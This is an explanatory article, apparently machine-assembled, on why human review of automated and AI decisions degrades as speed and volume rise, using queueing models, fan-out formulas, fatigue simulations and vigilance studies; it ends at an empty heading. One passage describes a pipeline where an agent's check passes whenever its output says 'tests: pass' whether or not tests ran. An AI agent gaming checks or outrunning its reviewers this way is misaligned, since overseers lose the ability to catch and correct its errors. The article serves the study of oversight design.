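# Why human-in-the-loop oversight can fail in fast, complex decision domains

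## What a human in the loop is for, and why speed and complexity may defeat it

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an automated system waits for a person to approve or decide before it acts. Banks use it for large payments, software companies for changes to their code, and armies for strikes. The person's job is to stop the machine's wrong decisions, and usually to take responsibility for those that go through. Since at least 1960, engineers and psychologists have argued that this safeguard weakens as machines speed up. Recent work on AI gives another reason for doubt. When one decision feeds into the next, a person who checks each one separately may find nothing wrong with any of them and still miss the harm they do together.

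An expenses system that pays no claim until a manager clicks "approve" has a human in the loop. A car that steers and brakes by itself on the motorway, while the driver watches the road and can take the wheel, has a human on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies people's roles in running AI systems, defines a human as on the loop when every default run of the process ends in a decision without the person's help, but some path exists by which the person can prevent, modify or override it. Escalation means passing a decision from the automated system to a person. A supermarket self-checkout escalates when it detects an unexpected weight, locks the till and lights a lamp to call the attendant.

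*Humanwashing* (2026) traces the "loop" to diagrams of robots, in which sensors and motors form a real circuit that an engineer can extend to include a person. A loan decision has no such circuit, because its information comes from many places and the outcome does not routinely flow back to them. When a person is described as in or on the loop, we therefore know whether the system waits for that person, but almost nothing about whether the person can catch a mistake.

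### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the claim that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that to do this a person needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, intentions that fit the role, and self-control (the ability to choose a course and follow it through, which a dull enough job can take away). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, builds on this list in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and adds sufficient time. Someone who reviews decisions therefore needs usable information, time, authority to stop the action, and the skill and motive to use them.

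A reviewer can have a screen full of information and still lack what they need to judge the work. For example, an engineer reviewing an AI agent's code may see a green tick before seeing any code. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) sketches a software pipeline in which a check succeeds whenever the agent's output contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not any test ran.

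How long a check takes depends on what the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether it shows a traffic offence. The EDPS notes that social-media moderators often have seconds to judge whether flagged material is harmful.

Human reviewers may have authority only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the right to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme matched tax records against welfare claims. Staff had the formal power to reject a bad debt notice and understood enough to do it, but they lacked a motive. Management set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed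 them on without proper review.

Both failures could have happened with a slower system. Excessive workloads contributed to the one in Poland, but a ban on overrides would make review ineffective even if advisers had plenty of time, and so would Robodebt's targets. A failed review is evidence about speed only if the reviewers had everything else they needed. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) usefully separates these issues, asking whether operators have a maximum workload per shift and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

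### The argument

The argument depends on reviewer capacity, the number of decisions per hour that the available people can check properly. Romanchuk and Bondar consider a check proper if, within the time available, the reviewer can reconstruct what went into the decision, what the system did with it and how it might plausibly fail.

1. A given staff of reviewers has a bounded capacity.
2. The number of automated decisions has no such bound, because an operator can always run more copies of the software.
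3. When decisions arrive faster than the staff can check them, the organisation must shorten each review, let decisions wait, or send fewer of them to people.
4. Shortened far enough, review turns into rubber-stamping, in which people approve without any check that would catch a bad decision. If decisions wait long enough, review turns into a bottleneck, and they go stale or do harm in the queue.
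5. Where effects are nonlinear, meaning out of proportion to their causes because of feedback, thresholds or interaction with other decisions, waiting costs more and checking decisions one at a time misses more.

It follows that above some speed nobody can keep a promise of proper and prompt human review for every decision.

Suppose a proper check takes six minutes, so one reviewer can check ten decisions an hour, while a group of AI agents makes 200. The reviewer could keep up by spending only eighteen seconds on each decision. If the reviewer instead spends the full six minutes, 1,520 decisions will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day, enough for nineteen more days of work. The agents could also send one decision in twenty to the reviewer and carry out the rest unreviewed. Hiring nineteen more reviewers would allow every decision to be checked properly, but they would fall behind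 if the number of agents doubled.

Human oversight may not require a person to review every decision. According to the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the European Union's 2019 expert guidelines define human in the loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, which they describe as in many cases not possible or not necessarily desirable. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest sorting actions by risk. Automated policy would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would review those that are irreversible, high-impact, novel or uncertain.

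Sterz and colleagues describe a version of the same idea from machine learning. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks, restricting the person's choice in this way makes the joint decision more accurate.

The argument therefore applies only where someone promises review of each decision or relies on it for safety. Romanchuk and Bondar limit their version in the same way, assuming that every decision needs an individual sign-off and that no one is responsible for a whole batch. They also exclude actions that are reversible or would do little harm if wrong. They propose making a person answerable for the batch or the system instead of the single decision.

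Sending fewer decisions to people carries a risk, because something must choose which ones to send, and people can't act on cases they never receive. The EDPS points out that a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its designers gave it no explicit way to hand over. In 2018, the health regulator raised concerns that the medical chatbot of Babylon Health, a company that worked with Britain's National Health Service, missed signs of serious conditions such as heart attacks.

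### What is arithmetic and what needs evidence

An organisation with too many decisions to review must shorten, delay or divert them. It is almost as certain that reviewers can check only a limited number, since a working day has only so many minutes. That limit depends on how long a proper check takes, which better tools can shorten. Software can in principle outrun any fixed staff, but finding out whether it does so in a particular office requires counting. Reid and colleagues asked a selection of companies in mid-2026 and found that few connected agents to one another by design. Some of the firms' customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time.

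Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions needing approval arise (G) with the rate at which a person can verify them (H). When G is no greater than H, the person who approves a decision also understands it. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, they argue, the time per decision falls below the minimum needed to understand it, and approval becomes a ritual. The result is a "responsibility vacuum," in which a decision has taken effect but nobody had both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

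They say that the argument requires only that τ exists, not that its value be measured. This is easy to accept, since no one can understand a code change in a tenth of a second. They also claim that oversight fails suddenly, in a phase transition, rather than gradually, but they offer no data for this. A reviewer with half the necessary time might catch most bad decisions, or hardly any. Finding out requires measuring the detection rate, the share of bad decisions that reviewers stop, at different speeds. Approval records can't show this rate, because the log entry is the same whether the reviewer read carefully or glanced at a green tick.

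The same caution applies to Romanchuk and Bondar's claim that automated checks make things worse. A busy reviewer may plausibly rely on the extra checks and read less of the code. But the checks also catch some faults themselves, so total detection could rise even as the reviewer's share of it falls. They are asking who can answer for a decision, not how many bad decisions get through.

Waiting for human review can cost more when damage grows nonlinearly. Suppose a fault costs a firm $1,000 an hour, so a five-hour wait for review costs $5,000. If the fault spreads and the hourly damage doubles each hour, the same wait costs $31,000, over half of it in the last hour. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that when damage cascades from one system to another, regulators can sometimes succeed by acting early on limited information when acting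 later on full information would no longer work. Border closures, similarly, help most before a disease has spread.

Checking decisions one at a time can also miss errors that don't appear in any single file. Kolt and colleagues mention algorithms that predict house prices. The predictions influence what people pay, and those prices then feed into the next predictions. A reviewer who compared one valuation with recent sales would find it reasonable, because earlier valuations helped set those sale prices.

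Kolt and colleagues conclude from considerations like these that "manual human oversight and evaluation may be ineffective" and that automated oversight may become necessary, despite its own shortcomings. They are discussing governance on a large scale, for example when a stock-trading tool that many institutions use has a flaw. The passage doesn't measure how well reviewers perform, so it can support only a tentative conclusion.

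Nonlinearity can also help the reviewer. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a policy paper that faults AI regulation for assuming simple chains of cause and effect, Paz (2025) observes that small regulatory changes can have outsized effects while large interventions do surprisingly little. Feedback can damp a disturbance as well as amplify it, and when it does, waiting an hour for review does almost no harm. Anyone who argues that delay is dangerous therefore has to show, for each domain, that feedback amplifies disturbances or that a threshold is near. Where they can show this, the reply about sorting by risk also gets weaker. Reid and colleagues point out that agents running from one specification share its flaws, so their failures are correlated. An action that is easy to reverse once may be very hard to reverse after ten thousand copies of an agent have taken it in the same minute.

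### From process plants to AI agents

The worry about speed is older than the systems that now cause it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argued that people might be able to criticise a machine's work in principle but do so too late to matter. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time but lacked timely information.

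Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of this problem in process plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers who think human operators are unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave the operators to monitor the machine and do the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be a novice again when a fault occurs and the job requires more skill than usual.

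Knowledge of the plant's current state also fades, or never forms. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do this. Bainbridge added that making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This is the same inattention that lets a reviewer rubber-stamp a decision.

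Her strongest argument is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should override the computer's.

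Bainbridge still saw a role for people in the control room. If an operator must check the details of a computer's decisions, she argued, the computer has to decide by methods and at a rate the operator can follow, even if this makes the system less efficient. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. Where engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

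The same trade-off appears in research on AI agents in ordinary offices. *Relic* (2026) describes a continuously running organisation of AI agents and internal trials of a clearer display for the people who direct it. The display helped, but it did not give people more time to decide, and useful work sometimes went ahead while they were still deliberating. Pausing the agents gave people control, but the organisation then had to wait repeatedly for its operator. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and attack software, predicts that companies will not accept such delays. When software patches a flaw in seconds, an approval step is "not a safeguard but a bottleneck", and the paper expects companies to remove it. People would then move from approving each action to watching a stream of them, and later to reading a summary afterwards. This forecast is inferred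 from incentives, but it is believable.

Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and scrutiny weakens in several ways. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it, leads reviewers to stop forming their own views. Repeated requests wear them down until they approve by reflex. Some disengage, and over time they may lose the knowledge the work requires. This can happen long before a bad decision gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that review is working.

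Reid and colleagues recommend several remedies for saturation, including the sorting by risk that answers the argument about capacity. But sorting brings back Bainbridge's ironies. If software settles the nineteen easy cases and a person sees only the twentieth, that person gets only hard cases and loses the routine work that taught people how to handle them. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people, to keep them engaged and in practice, though each reserved decision uses some of the capacity that sorting freed.

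## What happens to a review queue when decisions arrive faster

A review queue can become slow well before decisions arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, because decisions arrive unevenly. Five may come in one minute and none in the next twenty, and the reviewer can't use the idle time to work on decisions that haven't arrived. Queueing theory gives a way to calculate these delays.

### One reviewer, random arrivals

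The simplest model has a single reviewer who takes decisions in order of arrival. They arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) an hour, and a reviewer who never ran out of work would complete μ (mu) an hour. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. As long as λ is less than μ, the average time from a decision's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ) hours.

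The bottom of this fraction is the reviewer's spare capacity, so the delay depends on how much capacity is left over.

Suppose a reviewer averages two minutes per decision however many arrive, so that μ is 30 an hour. At 15 decisions an hour, the average decision takes four minutes, two waiting and two under review. At 24 an hour it takes 10 minutes, at 27 it takes 20, and at 29 it takes an hour. The increase from 27 to 29 adds 40 minutes, compared with six for the increase from 15 to 24.

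At 60 an hour the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 30 every hour and reaches 240 by the end of an eight-hour day. Cutting the average review to one minute would stop this steady growth, but waits would still lengthen, more slowly, because a reviewer with no spare capacity never makes up the time lost in a lull. To bring the average back to four minutes, reviews would have to average 48 seconds.

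When work arrives faster than reviewers can check it, refusing to hurry protects the quality of their reviews but lengthens the queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a scheme for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, caps the total time an institution's examiners spend on review, for example at 100 hours a week. The cap limits the examiners' workload, but the backlog can still grow. If 120 hours of work arrived every week, 200 hours would be waiting after ten weeks, and a new submission would wait two weeks.

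Waits also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the average wait before a review starts is proportional to (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. In the simple model c is 1, and at 27 decisions an hour the average wait is 18 minutes. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait would be nine minutes. If nine reviews in ten took one minute and the tenth took eleven, the average review would still take two minutes, but the average wait would be 29 minutes.

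AI assistance can create this kind of spread. Bartolucci and Vivo consider an AI tool that drafts work quickly, but some of its errors get past the reviewer and return to the same team for repair. Suppose 24 cases arrive an hour and one person working without the tool spends exactly two minutes on each. With the tool, 95% of cases take one minute and the other 5% take 17. The average time per case falls to 1.8 minutes, but the average wait rises from four minutes to eleven. Rushed reviews can also create enough repair work to cancel the time they save. If each escaped error takes the team twenty minutes to repair, cutting a minute from every review saves no time once it lets through five more errors per hundred cases.

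### When harm grows in the queue

Some cases, such as a spreading software fault, cause harm while they wait for review. Suppose the harm doubles every five minutes. After t hours it has grown by a factor of e^(gt), where the growth rate g is about 8.3 per hour (12 doublings per hour times ln 2).

If every case took the average time, the harm would be modest. At 21 decisions an hour the average is 6.7 minutes, long enough for harm to grow about 2.5-fold. But some cases take much longer than average, and those do most of the damage. In this model the time from arrival to decision follows an exponential distribution, in which the chance of taking longer than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t). To find the average harm, multiply the harm at each possible time by the probability density of that time, and integrate:

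∫₀^∞ (μ − λ) e^(−(μ − λ)t) · e^(gt) dt = (μ − λ)/(μ − λ − g).

The probability of a delay falls exponentially with its length, at the rate μ − λ, while the harm it does grows exponentially, at the rate g. The average harm is therefore finite only if μ − λ is greater than g. At 15 decisions an hour, harm grows on average by a factor of 2.25 before the reviewer decides, and at 21 an hour by a factor of about 13. The average becomes infinite when arrivals reach μ − g, or about 21.7 an hour, so this is the reviewer's usable capacity, even though the reviewer is still idle for more than a quarter of the time at that rate.

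This is a simple calculation, not a finding about any real system. Real harm has a ceiling; for example, a thief can't take more than the account holds. The table gives the average harm as a multiple of its starting level, first with no ceiling and then with growth that stops at 100 times the starting level, which it reaches after 33 minutes.

| Decisions an hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to decision | Average harm, no ceiling | Average harm, ceiling of 100 |
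|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 min | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| 21 | 70% | 6.7 min | 13 | 4.8 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 min | no bound | 10 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 min | no bound | 29 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 min | no bound | 65 |

If harm has a ceiling, average harm no longer becomes infinite at 21.7 decisions an hour, but it still climbs steeply while the reviewer has time to spare. According to the formula, slowing the spread of harm would also increase usable capacity. If an automatic limit made harm double every 20 minutes instead of every five, capacity would rise from 21.7 to 27.9 decisions an hour. To get the same increase from faster review alone, the reviewer would have to cut the average review from 120 seconds to about 100.

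Another approach is to set a deadline. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building rules into AI agents, requires any rule that escalates an action to specify how long the action stays reversible. If the queue is too slow for that window, the system refuses the action. The average delay is a poor guide to how often this would happen. With a ten-minute window and the reviewer in the example, 8% of decisions would take too long if they arrived at 15 an hour. At 24 an hour, the average delay is ten minutes, and 37% would take longer. Refusal is also safe only where doing nothing is safe, as with a doubtful payment. It can't stop a fault that is already spreading.

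### Why extra staff help less in a surge

Adding reviewers to a shared queue works very well when decisions arrive independently. If one reviewer receives 24 decisions an hour, each decision takes ten minutes on average from arrival to completion. If ten reviewers share 240 decisions an hour, the average falls to 2.4 minutes, although each reviewer is just as busy. A new decision waits only if all ten reviewers are occupied, and then one of them becomes free about every twelve seconds.

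Suppose those 240 requests come from 1,000 machines, each of which sends one roughly every four hours. If the machines run into problems independently, the fluctuations mostly cancel out, and the hourly total typically differs from 240 by about 15, the square root of 240. An hour with as many as 300 requests would come about once a year.

In a common-cause surge, a single event causes many machines to escalate at once. A faulty update, or a power cut like the one that tested Waymo's remote helpers in San Francisco in December 2025, might cause 300 of the 1,000 machines to escalate in the same minute. The ten reviewers would need an hour to handle those requests alone, and because routine requests would keep arriving, the backlog would take about five hours to clear. Handling the burst in ten minutes would take 60 reviewers, 50 more than are needed on an ordinary day.

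Growth does not solve the problem either. If the operator doubles both the fleet and the staff, ordinary waits get shorter, because random variation grows only as the square root of the number of requests. But the burst also doubles, so clearing it takes as long as before. If harm doubles every five minutes, it doubles twelve times in an hour, enough to reach almost any upper limit.

Staffing plans based on average workload can miss the risk that several alerts arrive at once and have to wait. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), which trains robots to do delicate tasks with occasional human help, estimates how busy one person would be helping ten robots. In the most demanding task, handling a test tube, a robot needed 42 seconds of help for every 1,365 seconds of its own work. Ten such robots would occupy the person for only 31% of the time, but the paper notes that these averages "do not bound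 simultaneous alerts or waiting times." It suggests staggering the robots' work but does not test whether this helps.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists call the number of machines that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define it with two quantities. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person must spend on a robot each time it needs attention, and neglect time (NT) is how long the robot then works acceptably by itself:

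fan-out = (IE + NT)/IE.

A robot that needs one minute of attention and then works alone for nine has a fan-out of ten. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use a version that is easier to measure, activity time divided by interaction time. Activity time runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. A car needs steering almost whenever it moves, so its fan-out is one.

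Olsen and Wood tested the formula in 2004 by having students race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots each. Fan-out, measured as the average number of robots in motion, was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a short route. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots reached 9.1.

They also varied the robots' speed. For a middling type of robot that bounced off obstacles, a fivefold increase in speed cut fan-out from 4.4 to 1.6. For the simplest type at its fastest, fan-out fell to 0.9, so the students could not keep even one robot going all the time. A faster machine reaches its next problem sooner, but the person takes about as long as before to solve it. By the same logic, if an AI agent works for twenty minutes between two-minute reviews, one reviewer can handle about ten agents. If a faster model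 does the same work in ten minutes, the reviewer can handle only about five.

The formula is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used it to decide how many drones to assign each pilot in a study. A drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which needed five seconds. Taking manual control needed 38 seconds, and planning a new route needed 51. These times imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve.

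The fan-out formula's result would be too high as a staffing target. A person who supervises as many machines as it allows is busy all the time, like the reviewer whose cases arrive at rate μ. The formula works only if the machines need help one at a time. When two need help at once, one has to wait. A stopped machine generates no further requests, so the queue can't grow forever as it can in the earlier model, but the fleet does less work.

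Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added these waits to the formula, along with the time before the operator notices a problem. In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones with one of four levels of automation. Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. The reduction was smallest at the highest level of automation, in which the computer acted unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

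With only three people at each level, the exact percentages are rough. The unnoticed problems matter more, because a queue model assumes that every case joins the queue when it arises. When the person is only on the loop, a case may not join until someone notices it, and λ and μ don't account for that delay. Better displays don't always shorten it. One version of the software warned of future busy periods, and its users became so absorbed in rearranging the schedule that they missed current problems. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also found that older fan-out models were too optimistic, and attributed this to variables that conflate the robot's abilities with the person's behavior.

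### Does review fail suddenly?

In the queue model, the reviewer takes as long as each case needs while the others wait. Romanchuk and Bondar assume instead that the organisation values throughput over depth, so the reviewer hurries. They claim that review then fails all at once when the arrival rate (λ, which they call G) exceeds some multiple τ of the review rate (μ, which they call H).

For a single decision, the detection rate could drop sharply once review time falls below a threshold. If a reviewer needs 90 seconds to work out what a code change is for, a 60-second review may find almost nothing. But some decisions need 20 seconds and others ten minutes, so as review time shrinks, reviewers fail on the hardest decisions first. Across the whole queue, the detection rate would probably fall gradually, even if every individual decision had a sharp threshold.

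Reviewers can also ration their effort. When decisions arrive at twice H, a reviewer could check every other one properly and approve the rest unchecked. This would halve the detection rate, and at four times H it would fall to a quarter, which is a serious but gradual loss. This gradual decline also fits Romanchuk and Bondar's own definition, which applies to one decision at a time. At twice H, only half of the decisions would have no one who both approved and understood them.

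Bartolucci and Vivo assume a smooth curve instead. In their model, the chance that an error survives a review of length r is

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞)e^(−κr).

Here p₀ is the chance of missing an error with no review, p∞ is the chance that remains however long the review lasts, and κ (kappa) measures the reviewer's skill. Suppose that every error gets through without review, that 10% of errors are undetectable, and that a two-minute review misses 20%. The formula then gives a miss rate of 40% for a one-minute review, 62% for 30 seconds and 78% for 15 seconds.

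This curve is also an assumption. Suppose twice as many decisions arrive as the reviewer can check in full. On the smooth curve, spending one minute on each decision misses 40% of errors, while spending two minutes on half of them and skipping the rest misses 60%. If detection instead has a sharp threshold at two minutes, one-minute reviews catch nothing, and reviewing half the decisions in full is much better. A manager who accepts that τ exists still has to know the curve's shape to choose between these policies, so someone should measure it.

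Scrutiny may also weaken before G reaches H, because each minute spent on one case in a long queue delays every case behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo show that an ideal reviewer who weighs this delay against the harm from errors should respond to congestion by checking fewer AI drafts and spending less time on those they do check. Some apparent rubber-stamping may therefore be a reasonable response to congestion, though this result is not based on observing real reviewers.

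The queue does have one threshold, at λ = μ, but it concerns waiting time, which grows without limit as λ approaches μ. One option Romanchuk and Bondar offer is to run fewer agents so that G stays within H. A firm with 29 decisions an hour and a capacity of 30 meets that condition, yet each decision takes an hour to get through review. Another of their options is to give the automated system the authority to act and make the organisation liable for the results, which removes both the queue and the reviewer.

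### Reviewers who tire

In most queue models, a reviewer is as accurate at the end of the day as at the start. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which models when an AI system should escalate to people who may already have a backlog, assumes that human work is perfect and constant. It suggests adding fatigue as a next step, since too much escalation might then make people less accurate as well as slower.

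*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. Turan compiled and hand-labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, deliberately including many hard cases. Of these, 83 were dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should not run at all. A software guard gives each action a risk score, escalates those above a chosen threshold and lets the rest run.

In the main example, the reviewer has a capacity of 25, meaning they catch every dangerous action in their first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20% at the 65th review, where it stays. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard lets it run or if a tired reviewer approves it.

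When the guard escalates everything, 57% of the dangerous actions get through. The safest setting escalates 64% of all actions and lets through 42% of the dangerous ones, which is about 35 dangerous actions instead of 47. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the safest setting escalates 72% of all actions and lets through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the guard escalates everything. In both cases, the system is safer when the guard escalates only some of the actions.

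The safest setting escalates 64% of the actions, which means 80 reviews, more than three times the reviewer's capacity of 25. It is still the safest because the guard is so poor at recognising danger that even a worn-out reviewer who catches one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer.

The benefit also depends on how the guard chooses which actions to escalate. If it chose at random, escalating more would always catch more dangerous actions in this model, because each additional review has some chance of stopping one. Full escalation does worse only because the lowest-scoring actions are mostly safe, and reviewing them leaves reviewers less attention for dangerous ones that come later. Fatigue is therefore a reason to escalate less only if something can choose well which actions to leave unreviewed, and that choice is the hard part of designs that fit the work to the people available.

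Turan states that the fatigue curve is assumed and that the result follows from it. Others have measured a decline in detection among people who approve coding agents' actions, but Turan did not fit the curve to any such data. The curve depends only on the number of reviews, not their timing, so 80 reviews spread over a week tire the simulated reviewer as much as 80 in an hour. Because a fresh reviewer in the model never makes a mistake, the true share of dangerous actions that get through would probably be higher at every setting.

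Turan credits the idea of the tiring reviewer to FALCON, a method from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). FALCON decides whether software or a person should classify each image in a series, based partly on how many images the person has already done. The people are simulated here too, and they improve briefly as they warm up, then decline. Sharing the work was more accurate than leaving all of it to either the person or the software when the people tired at a normal or fast rate, but not when they stayed above 80% accuracy throughout.

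How fast real people tire therefore determines whether the safest arrangement lies in the middle. Zhang and colleagues cite one measurement in which the recall of people reading mammograms (breast X-rays) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings, a much slower decline than Turan's fall from 100% to 20% by the 65th review. If reliability fell that slowly over Turan's 125 actions, each extra review would reduce later catches by an average of about a twentieth of one catch. It would then be worth escalating any action with more than about a 7% chance of being dangerous. With a guard as weak as Turan's, that would mean escalating nearly every action.

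## Experiments on people who monitor reliable machines

Turan's simulated reviewer misses more as the reviews mount up. Real people also miss things when they have plenty of time and little to do. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported tests in which people watched a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps. They had to report occasional double steps, and they began to miss more of them after about half an hour.

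Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories in which a signal appeared about every two minutes. At the start of a watch, people detected between 67% and 85% of the signals. Within about two hours, their detection rates had fallen by between 10 and 20 percentage points.

Tiredness explains only part of the evidence. Mackworth found that a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, but so could feedback on performance or a telephone call, which provides little rest. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

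Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may get worse at telling a signal from a non-signal, or they may tell them apart as well as before but want to be surer before they report one. Some early investigators thought that this caution explained most misses when events came slowly, and that discrimination suffered more as events came faster. That would directly link speed to poor oversight. But the review questions much of the evidence for this link, partly because people may stop attending to the display for a while, which is hard to distinguish from the other two changes in the data.

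### Trusting a machine that usually works

Unlike Mackworth's observers, the forty participants in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had a machine to rely on. They flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

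After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures, which the researchers called complacency. Some of the constant routines were poor, so a machine that always behaves the same way may make the person watching it complacent even if it isn't very good.

In the same work, people who had nothing to do except monitor caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This result could support giving reviewers no other duties, but it is weak evidence about a full shift because the sessions ended after half an hour, about when Mackworth's observers began to miss more signals.

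*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of what people miss with and without a machine's help. The test also appeared in a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Eighty students kept a simulated aircraft on target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

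The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students working without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Students using the aid therefore caught about 59% of its omissions and 35% of its wrong instructions.

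Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. They gained more from its correct prompts than they lost by relying on it. The aid is therefore worth using when a pilot wants help with a busy cockpit, but their reliance on it is a concern when the pilot is expected to catch its mistakes.

The students underestimated how reliable the aid was. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed 81%. Students who agreed more strongly that it let them "off-load responsibility" for the task missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that telling reviewers the machine's true error rate may not be enough to prevent such errors.

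### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

A good machine also makes few errors, and people are bad at finding rare things even when no machine is involved. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later researchers found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

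The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players' unfamiliarity with the rarest items may explain some of that gap.

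When a system becomes more reliable, fewer errors can get through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose reviewers of AI output behaved like Wolfe's searchers. Among 1,000 outputs, they would miss 35 of the 500 errors from a system that was wrong half the time, and three of the 10 errors from a system that was wrong 1% of the time. The second system is far safer, but it is dangerous to assume that its reviewers will still catch 93% of errors.

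Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Habit may also contribute. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can start to give that answer too quickly. They can often catch these slips if the software lets them correct their last response.

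Giving people more time does not reliably help. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before people could answer and an eye tracker that showed them which parts of the image they had not looked at. An organisation could therefore hire enough reviewers to give every decision its full six minutes and still miss many of the rare bad ones.

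Becker and colleagues had more success with planted targets. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials. In one condition they added 50 trials, with feedback after each. Half the students saw a T in every added trial, and the other students saw one in half of the added trials. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra trials, without raising more false alarms. Airports already use a similar system, which projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

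Planting works best for errors that someone has thought of. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two letters at once, planting mostly helped them find the letter that was planted more often. Planting is also not clearly better than older methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also produced more false alarms.

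### Seeing the machine's answer first

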